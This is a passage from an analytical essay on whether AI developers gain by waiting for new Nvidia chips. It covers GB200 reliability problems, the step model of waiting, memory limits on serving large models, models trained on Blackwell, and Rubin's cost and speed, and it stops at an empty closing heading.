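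Later reporting supports the claim that installation went badly. Executives at several cloud providers told The Information that they expected racks of the next generation, Vera Rubin, to be much easier to install than the Blackwell racks were in 2025. Its reporter wrote that Nvidia's largest customers had "struggled mightily" with the new technology and kept quiet about it. These executives are unnamed too, but they were describing a finished episode, so they had less reason to exaggerate. The evidence for technical trouble is therefore fairly good, though the evidence for how much each customer cut is much weaker.

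### Why one failure can stop 72 chips

The GPUs in a GB200 rack can split each layer of a model between them, as those in an H100 server do. Each GPU then needs the others' results before it can continue, so if one GPU or link fails, the rest have to stop.

In an H100 server, one bad GPU takes all eight out of service. In a GB200 rack without spares, Patel and colleagues explain, one bad GPU can force the whole rack out for a considerable time. To see how much the larger group matters, let *n* be the number of GPUs that go down together, *r* the time a repair takes and *M* the average time before a single GPU fails. A GPU is idle whenever any member of its group is under repair, so

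$$\text{share of GPUs out of service} \approx \frac{n\,r}{M}$$

Suppose that each GPU runs for five years on average before failing, that a repair takes one day, and that the whole group is out of service during the repair. With groups of eight, about 0.4% of the GPUs would be out of service at any time. With groups of 72, the share would be about 4%. Backplane faults would add to these figures.

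Nvidia recommends keeping at least one compute tray in each rack as a spare, so that its GPUs can replace a faulty one without stopping the rack. According to SemiAnalysis, this is why Nvidia chose 72 GPUs per rack. Reserving two trays leaves 64 GPUs, and developers can divide a model evenly among 64 in many ways. Nvidia also considered an air-cooled rack of 64 GPUs, but reserving one tray would have left 60, a much less convenient number.

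Spares cost money. With two trays in reserve, a developer pays for 72 GPUs and trains on 64. The GB200's paper advantage over the H100 in computing per dollar then falls from 1.56 times to about 1.39. In the step model, that shortens the longest useful wait for a 100-day run from 36 days to 28. (H100 clusters also need spares, but a spare server can cover for any failed server in the cluster, so the share of idle chips can be much smaller.)

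### The GB200 in August 2025

By the time Patel and Nishball compared the H100 and GB200 systems on 20 August 2025, Nvidia had been selling Blackwell in volume for more than six months. They estimated that an H100 server with its networking and storage cost a large cloud company about $250,000, or $31,000 per GPU. A GB200 rack cost about $3.9 million on the same basis, or $54,000 per GPU. The GB200 cost only modestly more to run, mainly because of its power use. With purchase and running costs combined, a GB200 GPU cost about 1.6 times as much as an H100, the ratio already used in the step model, so it had to deliver at least 1.6 times the performance to be worth the money.

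Patel and Nishball wrote that at that date even the most advanced operators could not complete a large training run on GB200 racks, and that developers were still finishing frontier-scale runs only on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. They blamed immature software and poor reliability. The copper backplane remained unreliable even after long burn-in tests, and the tools for diagnosing its faults lagged behind. Patel and Nishball urged Nvidia to improve those tools and to insist on stricter tests before manufacturers handed over racks.

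They nevertheless judged that the GB200's ramp was only slightly slower than those of earlier generations. The H100's history supports this judgment. Patel and Nishball date the start of the H100's mass deployment to either January or May 2023. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its large H100-trained model, in July 2024, at least fourteen months later. By that standard, a new chip with no frontier-scale run after seven or eight months is not unusual.

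The gap between announcement and deployment was also similar. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, and mass deployment came 10 to 14 months later. GB200 racks reached customers in volume in the first half of 2025, 10 to 15 months after their March 2024 announcement. Blackwell missed the schedule Nvidia had given its customers, but it took little longer than the H100 had. A developer that planned around the H100's record would have been less surprised than one that planned around Huang's second-quarter date.

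Patel and Nishball expected the software to improve considerably before the end of 2025. They also expected developers to design models around the larger group of linked chips, which would let the GB200 do more useful work. Developers later trained models on GB200 clusters, but anyone who had held a run back for the first racks in early 2025 would have waited well into the second half of the year.

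### H100s improved while Blackwell was late

Because Blackwell was delayed, it had to compete with an improved H100. The H100's hardware did not change during 2024, but Nvidia's engineers kept rewriting its software. They sped up the basic matrix calculations and reduced the share of each chip used to pass data to other chips. In Patel and Nishball's benchmark with a GPT-3-sized model, utilisation rose in both number formats.

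| Format | Utilisation, January 2024 | Utilisation, December 2024 | Speed achieved per chip (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 34% | 54% | 0.34 → 0.54 |
| FP8 | 29.5% | 39.5% | 0.59 → 0.79 |

After a year of software improvements, the same H100s did 57% more training work in BF16. That roughly matched the GB200's advantage in computing per dollar, which was 56% on paper. A developer that also switched from BF16 to FP8 during the year trained about 2.3 times as fast as before, close to the 2.5-fold increase in peak BF16 speed between the H100 and the GB200. Not everyone could make that switch, because training in a less precise format requires care to avoid harming the model. SemiAnalysis observed in 2024 that most customers of smaller cloud companies still trained in BF16.

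Training the GPT-3-sized model on 300 billion pieces of text in FP8 cost about $218,000 with the January software and $162,000 with the December version, not counting any profit for the owner of the chips.

These benchmarks probably overstate the H100's performance somewhat, because Nvidia's team provided the scripts and the tests ran on Nvidia's own cluster. When Patel and Nishball trained a larger model, Llama 3 405B, on up to 2,304 chips, utilisation stayed at about 54% in BF16. But Meta's actual training run reached only 41%, and this fell to 38% in a later phase with much longer passages of text.

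The gains then slowed. On a small Llama model, speed improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025. The H100 probably had few easy software gains left, while the GB200 was just beginning to get them. Software improvements can therefore favour the newer chip over a year or two, but in early 2025 the H100 still had the advantage of more mature software.

### Waiting or substituting at Phoenix

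Some customers choose to wait for new chips. Nvidia (2025) wrote in its annual report that demand for its current chips had fallen in the past when customers expected a new generation. After the *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Amazon's cloud business had halted orders for an older Nvidia chip, Amazon replied that it had moved only one project, a supercomputer called Ceiba that it was building with Nvidia, to Blackwell (GIXtools, *AWS clarifies Nvidia chip order*). Most large customers, however, were speeding up their purchases of Hopper in mid-2024 while they prepared for Blackwell, according to Nvidia's August filing.

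The clearest reported case of the opposite choice was at Microsoft's site in Phoenix, Arizona. According to Bajwa's summary, Microsoft had planned to install GB200 racks there with at least 50,000 Blackwell chips, but when the racks ran late, OpenAI asked Microsoft for Hopper chips instead. A market report, *Nvidia's customers are reportedly facing delays, shares extend decline*, identifies the substitute as the H200, a later Hopper chip with the H100's speed and more memory, and says the change greatly reduced the number of Blackwell chips at the site. Both accounts rely on The Information's unnamed sources, and neither implies that Microsoft or OpenAI dropped Blackwell altogether.

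The option depended on Hopper chips being easier to get than in 2023. By August 2024, Nvidia was telling investors that Hopper supply had improved, and it kept shipping Hopper while Blackwell was late.

Hopper was slower, though. By the power figures used earlier, a site that could run 50,000 GB200 GPUs could run about 68,000 H100s or H200s. The GB200 version of the site would have been about 1.8 times as fast at peak. (Finding room for the older chips might have been a problem in itself. At 20 kW a rack, 68,000 of them would fill more than 4,000 racks, compared with about 700 for the GB200s.)

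Under the step model, a run that would take 100 days on the Hopper version of the site justifies waiting up to 45 more days for the GB200 version. The actual wait was much longer. Seven months after the January report, Patel and Nishball found that nobody could yet carry out a very large run on GB200 racks. If the Hopper chips took two months to arrive and start work, holding out for GB200s would have meant waiting at least another five months, which makes sense only for a run that would take nearly a year on Hopper. OpenAI could not have known in January how long the problems would last, but the decision looks right in hindsight for any run of ordinary length.

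OpenAI, still short of GPUs in February 2025, may have wanted the chips for a large training run, for experiments or for serving ChatGPT. In each case, it preferred less computing power soon to more later. That is evidence against the idea that OpenAI was holding work back in early 2025 to get better chips. It is weaker evidence about 2024, when somebody chose to plan the site around Blackwell. That plan involved some waiting by choice only if Hopper chips could have filled the building before the GB200s were due.

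A developer that substitutes older chips instead of waiting for delayed ones can start training close to its original date, so the delay leads mainly to a smaller cluster instead of a later model release. At Phoenix, the substitution would have reduced peak speed by a factor of about 1.8 at the same power. At the trend of fivefold annual growth, training compute increases by that factor in about four and a half months.

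## Memory, serving cost and the size of models before GB200

A developer that installed Hopper chips in place of late GB200s could still train a large model on them, but running the finished model for users, known as serving or inference, places different demands on hardware than training does. Vladimir Nesov, whose system prices went into the step model, argues on the forum LessWrong that a model sized for 100,000 H100s was too big to serve well on the Nvidia systems of 2024. If he is right, the GB200 rack was worth waiting for even if it made training no cheaper.

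### Why serving depends on memory

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer holds many blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters a token uses, called the active parameters, determine most of the arithmetic. But all the parameters have to be in memory, because the next token might need any of the experts.

A model writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips serve a batch of many users at once, reading from memory the parameters and each user's KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. Reading a user's question costs less because the chips can process all its tokens in parallel. In Nesov's account, the cost of input therefore scales with the active parameters, while the cost of output scales with the total parameters plus the cache.

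A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by the fastest links. If a model's parameters and cache don't fit in one domain, the chips have to exchange results over a slower network for every token. Nesov thinks a model can be spread over a few domains without much loss, but that serving becomes slow and expensive when the model needs many.

### Sizing a model for 100,000 H100s

Nesov assumes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, which lies between the BF16 and FP8 totals for about three months on 100,000 H100s. For a mixture of experts, the formula of six operations per parameter and training token counts only the active parameters. If the best model for an amount of compute *C* has *N* active parameters and *k* training tokens for each, then

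$$C = 6N \times kN, \qquad N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6k}}$$

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 40 tokens per parameter. That model is dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter. Nesov assumes that a model with one active parameter in eight does best with three times as many, or 120. Then

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{5\times10^{26}}{6\times120}} \approx 8.3\times10^{11}, \qquad \text{total} = 8N \approx 6.7\times10^{12}$$

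This is about 830 billion active parameters and 6.7 trillion in total, which Nesov rounds to 7 trillion. In FP8 each parameter takes one byte, so the parameters take up 6.7 terabytes (TB). Nesov's rule of thumb is that the cache needs at least as much memory as the parameters, which brings the total to at least 13.3 TB.

An H100 server has 0.64 TB of memory and a GB200 rack has 13.4 TB. The model and its cache just fit in one rack, but would need 21 H100 servers. The other memory figures in the table are Nesov's.

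| Scale-up domain | Chips | Memory | Domains needed for 13.3 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 21 |
| Nvidia B200 server | 8 | about 1.4 TB | 10 |
| Amazon Trainium2 Ultra | 64 | about 6 TB | 3 |
| Google Trillium TPU pod | 256 | about 8 TB | 2 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 13.4 TB | 1 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | about 20 TB | 1 |
| Google Ironwood TPU pod (smallest) | 256 | about 50 TB | 1 |

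The size of the model depends on assumptions that no developer has confirmed. Each row below changes one part of the calculation.

| Assumption | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory for parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's example | 830 billion | 6.7 trillion | 6.7 TB | 100 trillion |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about the BF16 total) | 650 billion | 5.2 trillion | 5.2 TB | 77 trillion |
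| 40 tokens per active parameter | 1.4 trillion | 11.5 trillion | 11.5 TB | 58 trillion |
| 480 tokens per active parameter | 420 billion | 3.3 trillion | 3.3 TB | 200 trillion |
| One in 32 active, 240 tokens each | 590 billion | 19 trillion | 19 TB | 140 trillion |
| Dense, 40 tokens each | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 TB | 58 trillion |
| BF16 instead of FP8 for serving | 830 billion | 6.7 trillion | 13.3 TB | 100 trillion |

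The memory a model needs depends most on its sparsity. A model with a thirty-second of its parameters active needs thirteen times as much memory as a dense one. Compute has less effect, because model size grows only with the square root of compute. A dense model would fit in a few H100 servers but need 1.7 times as much arithmetic per token as Nesov's example.

The 100 trillion training tokens are also far more than the roughly 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A developer with fewer tokens of good text would have to repeat some, generate more, or accept a model larger than optimal for the compute.

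OpenAI aimed to train GPT-4.5 with ten times GPT-4's compute. Under Nesov's ratios, that would imply about 540 billion active parameters and 4.3 trillion in total. OpenAI never published the model's size. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*, reported outside guesses of 4 or 5 trillion parameters, which agree with this calculation but may rest on similar reasoning.

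### GPT-4.5's price and withdrawal

OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to its *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. Kahn put this at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. On launch day, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "very large and compute-intensive" and wrote that it was still deciding whether to keep the model in its API as it balanced that against building future models.

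In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published on 14 April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would turn GPT-4.5 off in the API on 14 July. GPT-4.5 had been released less than seven weeks earlier. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many important capabilities at much lower cost and latency. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, so GPT-4.5 was about 37 times as expensive for input and 19 times for output.

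The two models' scores only partly support that explanation. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, against 38.0% for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 scored higher on a test of graduate-level science questions (69.5% against 66.3%) and on OpenAI's own hard instruction-following test (54.0% against 49.1%). OpenAI gave up a model that was better at some things because those advantages didn't justify the cost of running it.

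This is good evidence that serving cost limited the size of OpenAI's products in early 2025. It is weaker evidence for Nesov's specific explanation. The company was short of GPUs of every kind, so it would have had reason to ration a large model even if each server had held plenty of memory. The prices don't have the pattern he would predict either. A shortage of memory per domain should raise the cost of output more than the cost of input, yet GPT-4.5's input price was 30 times GPT-4o's and its output price only 15 times. (Prices are commercial decisions, and OpenAI may have set these mainly to discourage use.)

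GPT-4 also fits the argument poorly. At the rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters, its weights alone would fill three H100 servers in FP8 or six in BF16. OpenAI still kept it in the API for more than three years, and the company's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. A model several times too large for one server was therefore a workable product, at least at GPT-4's prices.

### What it costs to cross between servers

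The most direct independent test comes from *Inference economics of language models* (2025) by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI. The paper models how fast and how cheaply a group of chips can serve a given language model. It adds up the time for arithmetic, memory reads and communication, then searches for the best group size and batch size. Erdil didn't fit his model to data, but its results roughly match the speeds and prices of commercial providers.

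Erdil's model puts GPT-4 on a group of 100 H100s, or about 13 servers, assuming the rumoured design and 16-bit numbers. Each user gets 61 tokens a second, at a cost of $4.53 per million output tokens if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. OpenAI charged $60 for the original GPT-4, about 13 times as much. This comparison makes the hardware look somewhat better than it was, because OpenAI set that price in 2023 and Erdil's model assumes a well-optimised system. Even so, a company could spread a model over a dozen servers and still run it cheaply enough to sell.

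Erdil concludes that efficient setups on Nvidia hardware are "generally not constrained by availability of memory". An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read all 80 GB of its memory. If the chips' memory is full and they have to read all of it for each token, each user can get at most about 41 tokens a second. A provider that wants to go faster has to spread the model over more chips, and the extra chips bring more memory than it needs.

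This is about the amount of memory, though, while Nesov's argument is about how much of it sits behind fast links. Erdil's results partly support that argument. In Erdil's model, the main obstacle to fast output is latency, the fixed delay each time chips exchange results, which is longer between servers than inside one.

His formula for that delay gives a rough idea of the difference. For *G* chips spread over *S* servers, one exchange takes

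$$6.8 + 1.2\left(\sqrt{G/S}-1\right) + 10\log_2\sqrt{S}\ \ \text{microseconds}$$

The 168 H100s in 21 servers that would hold Nesov's model need about 31 microseconds per exchange. A GB200 rack, treated as one server with 72 chips, would need about 16. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer. With 100 layers, the delay per token is then about 12 milliseconds on the H100s and 6 on the rack. Saving 6 milliseconds is worthwhile when reading a full memory takes 24, but it would not make an unusable model usable. The formula describes older Nvidia systems, so applying it to the rack is an extrapolation, and the calculation ignores the slower rate at which data moves between servers.

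Mixtures of experts are also easier to split across chips than dense models, because a developer can put different experts on different chips and send each token only to the few experts it uses. Erdil finds that the volume of communication stops growing once there are more chips than active experts. The Chinese company DeepSeek serves DeepSeek-V3 this way. The smallest unit it uses to generate output is 40 servers with a total of 320 GPUs, or about 25.6 TB of memory if each GPU has 80 GB. That is far more memory than the model's parameters need, and the unit spans many more domains than the "few" that Nesov considers comfortable.

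Some evidence does suggest that the boundary of a domain matters. Erdil finds that storing a model in half as many bits usually cuts the delay per token by about 20%, but by much more when the smaller version fits inside a single chip or server. His results for short conversations also understate the need for memory in long ones. In his example, Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, needs 36 GB of cache for one conversation of 100,000 tokens. With more than about seven such conversations in a batch, the chips spend longer reading the cache than the model's parameters. Reasoning models produce long texts before they answer, so they reach this point sooner. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much cache per token, which weakens the rule that the cache needs as much memory as the parameters.

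At SemiAnalysis's prices for the largest cloud companies, the 168 H100s cost about $197 an hour and the rack's 72 GB200 GPUs about $134. The rack gives about 1.5 times as much memory per dollar, but its memory isn't unusually cheap, because speed per dollar improves by a similar amount. The GB200's new feature is a 21-fold increase in memory behind fast links, though on Erdil's figures the benefit is probably much less than 21-fold.

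### Google's and Amazon's chips

If domain size limited the size of models served on Nvidia hardware, developers with bigger domains should have been serving larger models. Google had long been able to spread a model over many TPUs. In 2022 its researchers served PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, at 32 milliseconds per token on TPU v4 clusters. Erdil uses these results to check his work.

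Before there were enough GB200 racks to serve a large user base, Nesov thought the largest flagship models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He guessed that each had several trillion parameters and that the companies served them on Trillium and Trainium2 Ultra. He expected OpenAI, which depended on Nvidia, to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until mid to late 2026. xAI also used Nvidia chips but had fewer users, so he thought it could offer a larger model sooner with fewer racks. By this account, a developer has to wait until it has enough racks to serve all its users, which takes much longer than getting the first ones.

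The pattern fits the argument, but Nesov is guessing both the sizes of the models and the chips that serve them. A more independent source is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall, calibrated on models of known size. It finds that several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest openly released one. But its estimates are uncertain by a factor of about three, which is too coarse to show whether a model would have fitted comfortably on a few B200 servers or needed a GB200 rack.

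The timing of the shrinkage also suggests a cause that affected everyone. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He attributed the change mainly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT, better training recipes, and reasoning methods that make each model generate more tokens. He didn't list memory per domain among the causes. In his view, the hardware of 2024 could have served even a model 50 times as large as GPT-4, but at 10 to 20 tokens a second and about $3,000 per million output tokens, a price few customers would have paid.

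### Training a large model and serving a small one

A developer can train a large model and serve a smaller one that is trained to imitate it, for instance on text the large model wrote. This is called distillation, and Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. The large model can run slowly on whatever chips are available, because no user is waiting for its output. A developer can also train a small model on far more text than is optimal, as Meta did when it gave Llama 3 70B much more training compute than Llama 2 70B at the same size.

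Epoch AI is unsure how much inference cost influenced OpenAI's choice of a smaller pretraining run for GPT-5, because OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it if speed or price had been its only concern.

But distillation loses factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* proposes that a model stores only a few bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a small model can't hold everything a large one does. A developer that wants to sell that knowledge has to serve the large model.

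Distillation also doesn't help with reinforcement learning on the large model itself, which requires that model to write out many attempts at each problem. Epoch AI cites the extra time and compute this takes as one reason post-training is harder on larger models. Nesov similarly argues that hardware with slow output allows fewer training steps in a run of a few months, so a model that is hard to serve is also hard to turn into a reasoning model. The first GB200 racks could help with this training before there were enough of them to serve the public.

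Serving limits therefore explain why companies sold small models in 2024 and early 2025 better than they explain a delay in training large ones. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on H100s without waiting for a rack that could hold it. OpenAI might have expected Blackwell to arrive on Nvidia's original schedule and make the model cheaper to serve by the time it was ready, but no public evidence shows that the company planned this.

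## 2026: Blackwell clusters in use and the arrival of Rubin

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on H100s. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found that even the most advanced operators still could not finish a large training run on GB200 racks. By April 2026, OpenAI had released a model that it said it had trained at a GB200 site. Rubin began shipping in volume a few months later, so developers again had to choose between the chips they could get and the next generation.

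### Models trained on Blackwell

The first public sign came with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In the Nvidia blog post *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, Eassa wrote that OpenAI had trained and deployed the model on Nvidia systems that included Hopper chips and GB200 racks. He didn't specify which hardware was used for each job, so OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.2 mostly on Hopper and used the racks to serve it.

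The evidence for GPT-5.5 is better. OpenAI released the model on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5 at its flagship site in Abilene, Texas, which runs GB200 systems on Oracle's cloud.

"Trained" could mean pretraining, post-training or both. Altman said on 11 March that OpenAI was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would be the best in the world. If he meant GPT-5.5, the run was still going six weeks before the release. GPT-4.5 was released four to six months after its main run ended, so the work under way in March was probably post-training. Nesov also thinks it was probably post-training, because OpenAI needed the GB200 racks for reinforcement learning on a model of that size but could have pretrained it elsewhere.

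Eassa also lists Cohere, Mistral, Reflection, Thinking Machines Lab and Black Forest Labs as training on Blackwell, though none of them trains at the scale of OpenAI's largest runs. Anthropic and Google can train on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, so their 2026 models may depend little on Nvidia's schedule.

No reliable estimate of training compute exists for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Nesov guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 60 times the compute used for GPT-4, for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for GPT-5.5. He assumes that a developer used about 300 MW of chips on one run for three months, at 40% utilisation in FP8. This is a guess based on the resources available to such a company, not on information about either model.

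### From announcement to model

The dates now allow a rough comparison of Hopper and Blackwell. The months in brackets count from the announcement.

| Milestone | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2022 | March 2024 |
| First production shipments | October 2022 (7) | November 2024 to January 2025 (8–10) |
| First large model partly or wholly trained on it | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (28) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (21) |
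| Later, better-documented case | GPT-4.5, February 2025 (35) | GPT-5.5, April 2026 (25) |

Llama 3.1 405B came out 21 months after the first H100 systems shipped. GPT-5.2 came out 11 to 13 months after Blackwell shipped, and GPT-5.5 15 to 17 months after. Developers therefore seem to have released models trained on Blackwell sooner after shipment than they did with Hopper, despite the Blackwell rack's early faults.

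The comparison probably flatters Blackwell, though. Meta did the whole of Llama 3.1's training on H100s, while OpenAI may have used GB200s only for the last stage of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. A post-training run can start on fewer racks and finish sooner. If the test is a frontier model pretrained entirely on Blackwell, no developer has confirmed one, and the lag could be much longer than the table suggests. (Smaller H100 models also came out well before Llama 3.1 405B.)

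### How much of Abilene was running

Oracle leased eight buildings at Abilene for OpenAI, with room for around 400,000 Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*. Only two were complete in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reported that both were already running training and customer workloads and the builders planned to finish the other six by mid-2026.

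Two of eight buildings would hold about 100,000 chips. If OpenAI had given all of them to one run for 100 days, at 40% utilisation in BF16, the total would have been

$$100{,}000 \times 2.5\times10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 8.6\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about 41 times GPT-4. This is close to a ceiling for a BF16 run of that length at Abilene before GPT-5.5 came out. The real figure could be far lower, because the buildings were also serving customers.

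The full campus would deliver four times as much. In the cluster-size version of the step model, if a run would take 100 days on all eight buildings, it is worth waiting up to 300 days for them instead of starting on two. OpenAI had two buildings in autumn 2025 and six more due in mid-2026, which was within that limit, so it had a good reason to postpone its largest run until the other buildings were finished, regardless of any new chip.

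Power was also late. Saxena (2026), in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*, reported in September that Crusoe, the company developing the site, had built a 300 MW gas plant there because the grid could not yet supply enough. By then, Crusoe was supplying the first 1.2 GW of the campus from both the grid and its own generators. Most of the buildings therefore probably had power by September, but this doesn't show how many racks were working.

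### Rubin ships

Nvidia's announcements are a poor guide to when a customer could train on Rubin. The company declared the platform in "full production" in early 2026, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Rubin AI servers to ship to customers by August this year*, and Huang did so again in June, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. But when customers received their first samples in early 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, still promised production shipments only for the second half of the year (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*). Zuhair's sources cite a more useful forecast from an executive at the server maker Quanta, who expected the first racks by August, in modest numbers.

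Rubin then ramped up quickly, bringing in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, against Blackwell's $11.0 billion in the quarter to January 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told investors that the largest cloud companies had put Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. By November the racks were running at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle and CoreWeave (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*). The installation trouble of early 2025 does not seem to have returned, although the one-month figure is Nvidia's own.

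The coding-agent company Cognition was the first CoreWeave customer to run production workloads on Rubin, according to the Russian-language *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026). Cognition got up to 4.8 times the output of a GB200 rack when serving a model, and 3.8 times the output per GPU in reinforcement learning. These gains are larger than any measured so far for pretraining, so Rubin may first affect frontier models through post-training.

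If Rubin follows Blackwell's lag of 11 to 17 months from shipment to model, the first frontier models trained on it will appear between mid-2027 and early 2028. Nesov's 2025 forecast was similar, with training on Rubin starting in late 2026 at the earliest and more probably in 2027. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA confirms Vera Rubin launch for Q3 as Blackwell demand keeps climbing* puts the wider growth in shipments in the first half of 2027, which also fits this timing.

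### The step model applied to Rubin

In the step model, the longest useful wait is (1 − 1/*k*) times the run's length on today's chips. For Rubin, *k* is its speed divided by its cost, both relative to the GB200.

The best speed figures come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture of experts, 2.7 times as fast on 256 Rubin GPUs as on 256 GB200 GPUs. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small dense model, the ratio was 1.9. CoreWeave calculated both ratios from published results, and MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, has not verified them. Eassa reports that, on the largest model in an earlier round, the GB200 was 3 times as fast as Hopper and the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, was more than 4 times as fast. NVIDIA (2026) measured Rubin at twice the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3. Together,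 these Nvidia figures imply that Rubin is about 2.7 times as fast as the GB200, which agrees with CoreWeave's DeepSeek-V3 result. All of these Rubin speedups are smaller than the fourfold reduction in GPUs that Nvidia had advertised for training mixtures of experts.

Rubin's cost is harder to estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish rack prices. In 2025 Nesov estimated that a system of 30,000 Rubin racks would cost $150 billion, or $5 million per rack including its share of the buildings. That was 1.25 times the cost of a GB200 rack, which was about $4 million on the same basis. He based a later estimate on power use, with a Rubin rack drawing about 225 kW and a GB200 rack about 140 kW. Assuming that each gigawatt of data centre costs 20% more to run for a year with Rubin, he found that time on a Rubin GPU costs about 1.9 times as much as on a GB200 GPU. The later estimate deserves more weight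 because Rubin's power draw was better known by then, but it is still one person's estimate.

| Speed of Rubin relative to the GB200 | Longest useful wait for a 100-day run, cost ratio 1.25 | Cost ratio 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (BF16 peak) | 22 days | none |
| 1.9 (Llama 3.1 8B, measured) | 34 days | none |
| 2.7 (DeepSeek-V3, measured) | 54 days | 30 days |
| 3.5 (FP8 peak) | 64 days | 46 days |

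Nvidia announced Rubin's expected performance in March 2025, about seventeen months before production shipments began. Even under the assumptions most favourable to waiting, a developer with a 100-day run ready before June 2026 would have finished sooner by starting on Blackwell. At the higher cost ratio, a developer training in BF16 had no reason to wait for Rubin.

A developer buying in 2026 would more likely have compared Rubin with the GB300. Nvidia measured Rubin's performance at 2 times the GB300's on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 to 1.6 times on six other benchmarks, so for most of those models Rubin would be better value only if it cost less than about 1.5 times as much per GPU.

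The tests are also small. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that the largest Rubin entry used 1,024 GPUs, while the largest GB300 entry used 10,240. It also reports that software changes since the previous round had sped up Nvidia's existing chips by 20 to 85%, depending on the model. Software optimization for Rubin is just starting, so the chip's advantage will probably grow, but a developer that waits for these improvements will have to delay training beyond the chip's arrival.

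A customer could also have some Rubin chips without having a large cluster of them. If a Rubin GPU with its share of the system costs 1.25 to 1.9 times the $54,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated for a GB200, then $20 billion bought roughly 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs. The true number is probably higher, since part of a system's cost goes to other companies. A single cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have taken a third to a half of the estimated total, and many customers were waiting.

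### The case for pacing purchases

Nesov's argument about Rubin concerns buying clusters, where longer waits can make sense. Nvidia planned to ship Rubin one and a half to two years after Blackwell, and a larger version called Rubin Ultra about a year after Rubin. A company that could raise $150 billion for Rubin racks in early 2027 would have them for only about a year before Rubin Ultra arrived. Nesov therefore expected companies to spend somewhat less on the first version and save money for Rubin Ultra. By his estimate, the largest model of 2027 would then use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in BF16 instead of 5 × 10²⁸. He similarly expected a company to stop at about 1 GW of Blackwell for training and wait for Rubin.

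The length of the interval matters a great deal to this argument. Take the same four-year cluster as before, with computing losing half its value each year. Chips bought today are worth an amount proportional to 1 − 2⁻⁴. Chips bought *D* years later, with *k* times the price-performance, are worth *k*(2⁻ᴰ − 2⁻⁴). Waiting is better only if

$$k > \frac{1 - 2^{-4}}{2^{-D} - 2^{-4}}$$

To justify holding back, the next chip has to be 5 times as good per dollar with a two-year interval, 3.2 times with eighteen months, and 2.1 times with one year. So Nesov is right that holding back is much more reasonable with a one-year interval than with a two-year one.

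It is less clear that Rubin Ultra meets even the lowest of these thresholds. Nesov describes it as having twice as many processor dies per chip and twice as many chips per rack as Rubin. The bigger rack helps with serving and post-training very large models, but the extra dies add to the price and do not necessarily make computing cheaper.

Growing budgets further weaken the case for pacing. Nesov assumes that an AI company's revenue triples each year. If its chip budget grows at the same rate, a company that saves this year's whole budget adds only a third to next year's and goes a year without new chips. Pacing makes more sense for a single giant purchase financed with debt, which a company can't easily repeat a year later. Nesov also points out that a company that has planned to go slowly will find it hard to speed up if it suddenly has a reason to.

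### What developers did

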